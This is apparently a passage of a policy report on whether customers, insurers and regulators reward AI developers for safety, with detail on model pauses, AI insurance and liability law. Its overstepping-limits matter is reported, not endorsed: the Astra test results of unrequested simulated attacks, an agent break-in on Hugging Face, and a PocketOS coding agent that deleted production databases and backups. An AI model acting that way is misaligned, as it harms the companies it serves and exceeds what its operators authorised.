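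The shutdown also showed how hard it can be for a customer to leave. A technology executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* says teams who had planned for losing any supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. The article also cites a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, in which 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service. Companies in that position cannot switch within weeks, and contracts may hold others for months, so some customers who lost confidence in July may not leave until 2027.

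A shortage of computing power can also hide the loss of customers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the supply of computing power limits its business more than demand does, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Suppose a developer can serve 100 customers of equal size and 130 want its service. If 20 no longer want it after an incident, 110 still do, so the developer still serves 100 and its revenue does not change. The loss would show up only in a shorter waiting list, or in revenue later, when the developer had spare computing power.

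Worried customers had no obviously safer supplier to switch to. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most popular AI suppliers among American businesses on Ramp, had safety incidents within weeks of each other. Each had a larger share of those businesses in August than in April. A better test would need a comparable developer that had no incident, and customers who could easily switch to it.

### What the developers held back

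In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The July attack was one reason. OpenAI had also said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the most serious in its safety rules. Both reasons concerned security, not complaints from customers.

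Astra did reach that level, and OpenAI released it anyway. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. These restrictions helped to justify the release. OpenAI was offsetting if it would have withheld Astra without them, because it then spent at least part of the safety gain on an earlier release. If it would have released Astra regardless, the restrictions only lowered the risk. OpenAI also plans to loosen some of them and widen access, which would spend more of the gain.

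The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In simulations, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Safeguards would have to stop about 78 percent of such attacks just to bring Astra down to Sol's rate.

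OpenAI went further after the September incidents, saying it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

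OpenAI may have had more than one motive for shelving the model, since conscience, fear of customer complaints and fear of regulators would all have favoured that decision. An agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a poor product, and customers would soon notice. Senator Josh Hawley had also opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry.

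OpenAI shelved a more capable model but kept releasing others and competing on price. In October it introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, which is meant for high-volume work such as processing invoices and is priced 50 percent below two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI could not easily have stopped selling, since its operating loss had grown from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third.

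Anthropic said on 31 August that it had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The pause followed directly from the break-ins, and Anthropic presented it as part of its work on alignment and security.

A training pause may cost a developer less than it seems to, because when computing power is scarce, the unused chips can serve paying customers, and that revenue partly offsets the lost progress. Withholding a finished model is more expensive because the developer has already paid to build it. By that measure, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer will sacrifice sales for safety than any of the training pauses.

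### Anthropic's dropped pledge

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The new version dropped Anthropic's promise to pause the development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the promise with a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in certain cases, reviews by outside experts. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

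This is how a developer in a race reasons, but a pledge would have mattered most in a race, because a developer with close rivals needs something to make it pause. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause without having promised to.

The change means Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause, but it still can, as it did with some of its training in August. That pause lasted weeks and covered only the riskier environments, which is much less than halting development.

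Investors had shown little interest in earlier changes to the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some precise limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's value rose by more than $900 billion while its score stayed low. The low score clearly did not keep investors away, though they may have cared about it and still paid more because revenue was growing so fast.

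### A safeguard that customers resisted

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help it spot new kinds of cyberattack. Many businesses were used to "zero retention", under which the developer stores nothing. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers objected. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible users of its most advanced models and is testing a system that would hide customers' data even while its models process it.

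On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, in which customers store the records on cloud servers they control. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it involving stolen customer logins, which are difficult to detect without monitoring. So for nearly three months, Anthropic went without a check it considered important on those customers.

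An early version of the new system arrived on 23 November, a change that Bonifacic (2026) describes in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Software periodically scans the stored records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but only the customer can read the records. This should work well when a criminal has stolen a customer's login, because the customer also wants to stop the attack. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would know that something was wrong but could not look at the evidence.

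This gives optimists some support. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, and their objections led it to look for a safeguard that intrudes less on their privacy. The system keeps the 30-day records and much of the monitoring. But the customers were asking for data privacy, not better protection against cyberattacks on other people, and Anthropic gave up its own access to the records to satisfy them.

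Anthropic had good reason to listen to its largest customers, because the top five provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro. If thezvi is right that the retention rule contributed to the third-quarter slowdown, this safeguard cost Anthropic sales. The evidence that its break-ins also cost it sales is much weaker.

### The Defense Department dispute

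One large buyer penalised a safeguard more openly. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

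The military contract at stake was worth about $200 million, little more than 1 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic more by scaring off other buyers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

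Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A federal district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, a ruling that *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to 27 August. But in September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation. By late October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Other customers do not seem to have left Anthropic in large numbers after the government did. The share of American businesses on Ramp that paid for Anthropic's products kept rising that spring, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute, so it might have grown faster if the dispute had not happened. Some defence contractors may also have left, which would not be visible in these totals.

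Anthropic gave way on data retention but not on military use. It could afford to lose the military contract, whereas the retention rule affected business customers across many industries. It also found a technical compromise on retention, which may not be possible when a buyer wants the restrictions removed. In both disputes, though, the safeguard mainly protected people other than the buyer. The military, for example, had no commercial reason to value limits that protect people it might watch or attack.

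### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic cites the break-ins in its prospectus, published on 26 October, as an example of the unintended results of giving AI systems autonomy, according to Hindustan Times. The company tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that managing safety risks badly could hurt its brand and finances, NDTV Profit reports. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that it may discover a dangerous ability only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". New models could also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

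These warnings describe what could happen, not how many sales the company has lost. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a legal reason to do so, because investors can sue over a risk left out. A warning about lost customers is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose any.

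The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic's flotation in November was the largest in history, and a few days later its shares stood 4.7 percent above the offer price of $83, according to Metz. The offer price may already have reflected the risk of further incidents, so the small rise doesn't mean investors ignored it. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June but has postponed going public until 2027, so it has published no comparable document.

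The filing contains more about what it would cost Anthropic to stop. The company has committed to about $518 billion of computing power over ten years and must pay for roughly 80 percent of it whether or not customers use it, according to Observer. The required payments average about $800 million a week, and Anthropic would owe them even if it withheld a model.

The opinion article *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the prospectus shows who has the authority to pause a release, and argues that investors should test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. OpenAI came close to such a test in the autumn, when it had shelved its flagship release and its revenue was below its own projections.

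## Do insurers and regulators reward safer developers?

Insurers and regulators could reward developers for safety that customers don't notice, but in 2026 they mostly set minimum requirements. A minimum can keep the most dangerous products off the market. However, like a customer's minimum standard, it lets a developer trade any safety gain beyond it for speed. To discourage that, a reward has to grow as risk falls and shrink if the developer lets risk rise again.

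### How insurance could pay for safety

Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of cover against a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The insurer can expect to pay out $20 million a year, so it will charge an annual premium of at least that much. If a safety gain halves the chance, the expected payout falls to $10 million and the developer can ask for a lower premium. If the developer then releases a riskier model that brings the chance back to 1 percent, the premium goes up again. The developer therefore pays for offsetting the safety gain even if no disaster has happened and no customer has noticed the change.

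This works only if the insurer can measure the risk. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) also describes cruder tools. Insurers can require certain safeguards before they sell a policy, inspect the customer afterwards, refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms, and turn away applicants who look too dangerous. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insure AI systems, so his employer would gain if policymakers took his advice.

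Insurers set a minimum standard when they refuse coverage or require safeguards, but a premium that follows measured risk rewards customers for exceeding it. Some car insurance works this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an American study of drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who volunteered became 30 percent safer. In nuclear power, American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on their findings.

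None of this puts pressure on a company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs of accidents unless the law makes them liable. The comments criticise a California working group's draft report on advanced AI for suggesting that insurance alone would be enough. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help victims claim compensation.

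### What insurers will cover

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that much of the American insurance market uses. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The main one, CG 40 47, applies to general liability insurance, which covers businesses when they injure people or damage their property. It removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation that arise from generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes two narrower versions. CG 40 48 excludes only claims like defamation, and CG 35 08 excludes injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

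By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can use the exclusions they file, but the filings don't show how many policies contain them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend other suppliers to its clients.

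A blanket exclusion gives nobody a reason to choose a safer model, since a business loses its cover whichever model it uses.

Cyber insurance, which covers break-ins and computer failures, has moved in the opposite direction. Leading cyber insurers now add wording that confirms they will pay when AI causes a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a company with $5 million of cover might have only $500,000 for AI claims. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, says that the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face may well be covered by an ordinary cyber policy, but that the company whose agents carried out the attack is less likely to be.

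A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover failures such as models performing worse than promised or inventing facts, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that one of AIUC's founders used to work at Anthropic and another sits on the board of METR. These founders may therefore know more than most insurers about how to test a model.

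These policies are far smaller than the largest developers want. Munich Re will insure errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in describing unmet demand, but the head of Marsh's brokerage also sees too little insurance capacity for every kind of AI risk.

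### A deletion that fits no usual policy

In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases, which held the data for its live product. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this took nine seconds and destroyed the backups too. The newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had a valid digital key that gave it more access than it needed, and no criminal had broken in.

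A cyber policy usually pays when someone gains access without permission, but PocketOS had given its agent permission. General liability insurance usually doesn't treat lost data as damaged property, and CG 40 47 could exclude the claim anyway. Errors and omissions insurance pays when customers sue a company over its mistakes, so it might cover claims from PocketOS's customers but not the cost of rebuilding the databases. Some insurers have also sought approval to exclude all AI claims from errors and omissions policies. The Infosecurity Magazine article is an opinion piece that analyses typical policy wording, and a real claim would depend on the policy's exact terms.

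Insurers have begun to fill this gap. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 that covers agents exceeding their authority or acting without a required approval (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*). A company in PocketOS's position might be able to claim under it.

But this kind of policy compensates the deployer, and the agent's developer may lose nothing. The developer gains from being safer only if insurers charge less to companies that use its model. Suppose a deployer would pay $40,000 a year for insurance with one agent and $30,000 with a safer one. It could then pay up to $10,000 more a year for the safer agent and be no worse off. The deployer would learn from the two quotes about a difference in tail risk that it could never have found in a trial.

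Insurance can also discourage deployers from giving agents more autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine notes that existing policies become less likely to pay as an AI system moves from writing text to making changes on its own. This gives deployers a reason to keep approving important actions themselves, unless they assume their cyber policy covers everything.

### When insurers can reduce harm

People with insurance may take less care because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, a form of risk compensation in which the protection is financial. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

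A company that knew its risks and paid for all the harm it caused would take the right amount of care without insurance, so the moral hazard of insuring it could only make it less careful. Real companies often take too little care even when uninsured, because they may go bankrupt before paying their victims, expect a government rescue, or underestimate disasters they have never experienced. An insurer that inspects such a company and insists on safeguards may make it more careful, despite the moral hazard.

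Insurance therefore helps most where other pressures are weakest. Trout expects it to do little to reduce ordinary product faults, because customers already punish developers for those, and more to prevent catastrophes that hurt third parties. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from rare and severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but with frequent, minor pollution it sometimes seems to have increased harm or reduced it only slightly.

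If that is right, current AI insurance policies cover the wrong risk. They cover poor performance and invented facts, which are mostly reliability failures that customers can notice without an insurer's help. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm, war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

The table compares his main conditions with the position of the leading developers.

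| What helps insurers reduce harm | Do leading AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Yes, in Trout's view, because they are racing and much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals |
| A few large policies, which justify close inspection | There are few developers, but their AI policies are small |
| Clear liability, ideally without proof of negligence | No |
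| The insurer has to cover catastrophes | No |
| A specialised insurer, ideally one that its customers own | There are specialised start-ups, but they are small |
| A risk that stays stable enough to price | No |

Liability rules affect how much insurers reward safety, because an insurer can cut its losses either by preventing accidents or by helping its customers win in court. When victims have to prove negligence, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with the usual practice in its industry, so an insurer has good reason to bring careless customers up to that standard. It has less reason to help the best ones exceed it, since a higher standard could make its other customers easier to sue. Trout therefore prefers rules that make developers pay for certain catastrophes even if they were not negligent.

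He also thinks the government would have to create the market. He proposes that the law require the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes. They could not buy it from a "captive", an insurer that the developer owns, because a captive would be unlikely to challenge its parent company. Developers could set up a mutual, an insurer that they own together. If they didn't, the government could make commercial insurers form a joint pool.

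A weaker law might require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover against all kinds of AI accidents. Trout expects insurers to respond by selling policies and waiting for data on losses to build up. They can't do that with a $2 billion policy, because a single claim might ruin them before they had learned anything.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, since it also deals with complicated software, changing threats and companies that don't like to disclose their failures. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance largely failed to reduce customers' risk. Premiums depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, so better security seldom made insurance cheaper. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details,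 and they avoided more intrusive checks for fear of losing customers to competitors.

The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, is more optimistic. It cites a survey in which 96 percent of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them, and another in which 76 percent had invested in their defences so they could apply for cover. Security companies ran both surveys, and buying a product doesn't prove that a company had fewer break-ins.

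The strongest evidence in the association's report, which reflects less well on its members, is a study of 2019 to 2022 records from one of the largest American insurance brokers. The study compared these records with security scores from outside firms that scan companies' systems for weaknesses. The scores help predict break-ins, but whether a company got cover depended on its own answers to a questionnaire, and the outside score made no clear difference. Among small firms, a better score did not meaningfully lower the premium either. Insurers mostly protected themselves by limiting how much they would pay, especially to large companies.

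The study shows how insurers selected and priced their customers, but not whether those customers became more secure. It covers a single broker, and its comparison of applicants uses only two years of data. Still, if better security made no difference to the price, customers were not rewarded for it through their premiums.

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) reports that cyber insurance underwriters could take up to 25 percent off a premium for security measures. They set discounts case by case and relied on what applicants reported. The paper models an insurer that checks those reports only after a claim. An applicant may then get the discount without having the security measures, but risks being caught in an audit if it makes a claim.

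A discount can also be too small to matter. The Geneva Association gives the example of a company that could save $10,000 on a policy by making a security improvement that costs $100,000. The company has little reason to make the improvement unless it also prevents losses the insurer wouldn't cover.

Insurers had more success with minimum requirements. Trout and Tech Policy Press both credit insurers with helping to make it standard for companies to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But once a company has it, the requirement gives the company no reason to do more.

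*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* presents a model in which insured companies usually do less to prevent a break-in but more to limit the damage afterwards. That would be a poor trade if an AI disaster could not be reversed. Insurers also supply lawyers after an incident. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes keep the findings out of written records in case a court asks for them, so the insurer may never learn which safeguards failed.

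### Pricing a risk with few claims

Insurers have little history of AI losses to work from. Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, says the AI-related claims it is tracking could cost the industry around $100 million (IT-Online, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in its claims data. The true cost is probably higher, because insurers often record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or product liability.

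Trout replies that every new risk lacks data at first, and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was because testers can cheaply provoke failures in a live system. Insurers already base many AI policies on simulated tests. He adds that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved much more accurate than the government's estimate of one per 20,000 years. But nuclear plants change slowly, while an AI model may be off the market within months of an insurer testing it.

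Trout also argues that a crude premium is better than none. An insurer that can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one can still charge by the number of tasks. If a safety gain leads customers to double their use, the premium doubles too, which discourages offsetting the gain through heavier use. But the safety gain doesn't lower the premium, and a developer can offset it with a more dangerous model without paying more, as long as the number of tasks stays the same.

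Insurers would reward safety gains if they lowered premiums as test results improved. Hindustan Times reports that insurers test AI systems before covering them, but gives no example of a developer that paid less because its model passed by a wide margin.

### When one failure reaches every customer

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI failure. It should expect claims of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, $20 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 600.

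If all 10,000 companies use the same model and any failure affects them all at once, the insurer's expected cost is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's error. Reuters reports that some insurers are discussing policy exclusions for such events.

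Connected losses also weaken the reward for safety. The insurer needs access to $10 billion to pay claims in the bad year. If that access costs 3 percent a year, or $300 million, premiums must total at least $310 million, including $10 million for expected claims. A safety gain that halves the chance of failure saves only $5 million in expected claims, so it lowers the total by less than 2 percent.

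Insurers would save far more if a developer limited the size of a disaster than if it made disasters rarer, so they have a much stronger reason to reward containing failures. A developer could send each update to a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began to do after its faulty update. If that meant a failure could reach only half the customers, the insurer would need $5 billion instead of $10 billion, which would halve its costs.

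The safest model may not be the cheapest to insure. If most companies switch to it to get a discount, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. An insurer might then prefer its customers to use a mix of models, including some that fail more often.

### How much delay could a lower premium pay for?

A developer would weigh an insurance discount against the profit from releasing sooner. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. At 10 percent, a $50 million policy would cost $5 million a year. If a safety gain halved that price, the developer would save $2.5 million a year. For the developer in the earlier example, which loses $300 million in sales for each month of delay, a year's saving would offset the sales lost in about six hours.

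With $2 billion of cover at the same rate, the premium would be $200 million and the saving $100 million, which would pay for about ten days of delay. If the race raised the cost of a month's delay to $2 billion, as in the second version of that example, the saving would pay for only a day and a half.

These sums leave out an insurer's power to refuse cover. If the law required cover and no insurer would provide it, the developer could not release the model. Refusal could therefore hold back a dangerous release when a discount would not, but it would still only enforce a minimum safety standard.

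### What the law gives a developer that exceeds the minimum

The next table compares three developers under a rule that caps the yearly chance of disaster at 1 percent. The second column shows a legal minimum, the third shows a certificate that protects its holder in court, and the last shows the premium for $2 billion of cover, set equal to the expected payout.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Legal minimum | Certificate | Premium |
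|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | May not sell | No protection | $40 million |
| 1% | May sell | Protection | $20 million |
| 0.5% | May sell | Same protection | $10 million |

An insurance premium that depends on risk rewards a developer for cutting its model's failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a minimum standard that the model already meets does not. In practice, a minimum still gives developers some reason to exceed it, because tests are imprecise and a model that barely passes one might fail the next.

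The European Union's AI Act sets minimum requirements that developers must meet to sell in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model, tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, as much as a five-month delay would cost in the example above. But exceeding the minimum requirements doesn't give a developer any more access to European customers.

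The voluntary code of practice for these rules, published in July 2025, contains something closer to a reward. A developer that signs it normally has to let outside experts evaluate its most advanced models. It can skip that step for a particular risk if, among other conditions, the new model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one and scores no higher on relevant capability tests. A developer that uses a safety gain to make its model more capable could therefore lose the exemption, so this is one of the few rules that directly discourage offsetting. The benefit is small, though, because it saves only the time and money an outside evaluation takes, and developers compete hardest over models that are more capable than the last.

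California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the act limits fines to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The reports may still help indirectly by giving insurers and customers information they could use to compare developers.

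### Audits, labels and legal protection

Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, which could give customers a label they can trust. If auditors report only whether a developer complies, the safest developer gets the same result as one that barely passes. A published score would let the safest developer advertise its lead, but sellers can improve a score without making anyone safer, as the record of restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards shows.

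A label's credibility also depends on who awards it. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, where people could report auditors' misconduct. These rules could make a good audit more convincing to a bank or a hospital, though they would not directly benefit a safer developer.

An insurance policy can also serve as a label. Hindustan Times reports that insurers are selling policies to major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed a risk and will pay if the harm occurs. Someone buying a model would need to check what the policy covers, because coverage for invented facts is no evidence that the model won't help someone carry out a cyberattack.

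California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private organisations approved by the state attorney general certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate as a defence. This would give developers a strong reason to meet the certification standard but a weaker reason to exceed it. For example, if a certificate halved a developer's liability, an improvement that prevents $10 million of harm would save the developer $5 million instead of $10 million. The developer would also need less insurance, so insurers would have less influence over it.

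Minimum standards can reward a developer that leads on safety if the standards rise over time. A developer that invents a better safeguard may persuade regulators to require it of everyone, which forces its rivals to catch up. Similarly, car insurers lobbied successfully for compulsory airbags. But the reward is uncertain, may take years, and ends once rivals have adopted the safeguard.

### The White House Accord and public contracts

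The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to safety controls, audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord has no legal force. Signing it may please the government and reassure customers, but all six can claim that benefit equally.

David Sacks, an investor on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the Accord by refusing, in some circumstances, to protect a company's executives from personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem under it. Executives who feared losing that protection might fix problems sooner, but they might also discourage staff from reporting them, since a problem that nobody wrote down would be harder to use against the executives. An insurer could avoid this by refusing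 to pay only when executives ignored a report.

Governments could reward safety more directly as customers. Suppose an agency gives each bidder up to 80 points for price and performance and up to 20 for independently measured safety. A developer that raises its safety score from 10 to 15 could beat a rival that scores 4 points higher on price and performance. If it gave up that safety to build a more capable model, it would lose the 5 points and might lose the contract. So far, however, the US government has used its purchasing power to punish Anthropic for a safeguard, in their dispute over military use.
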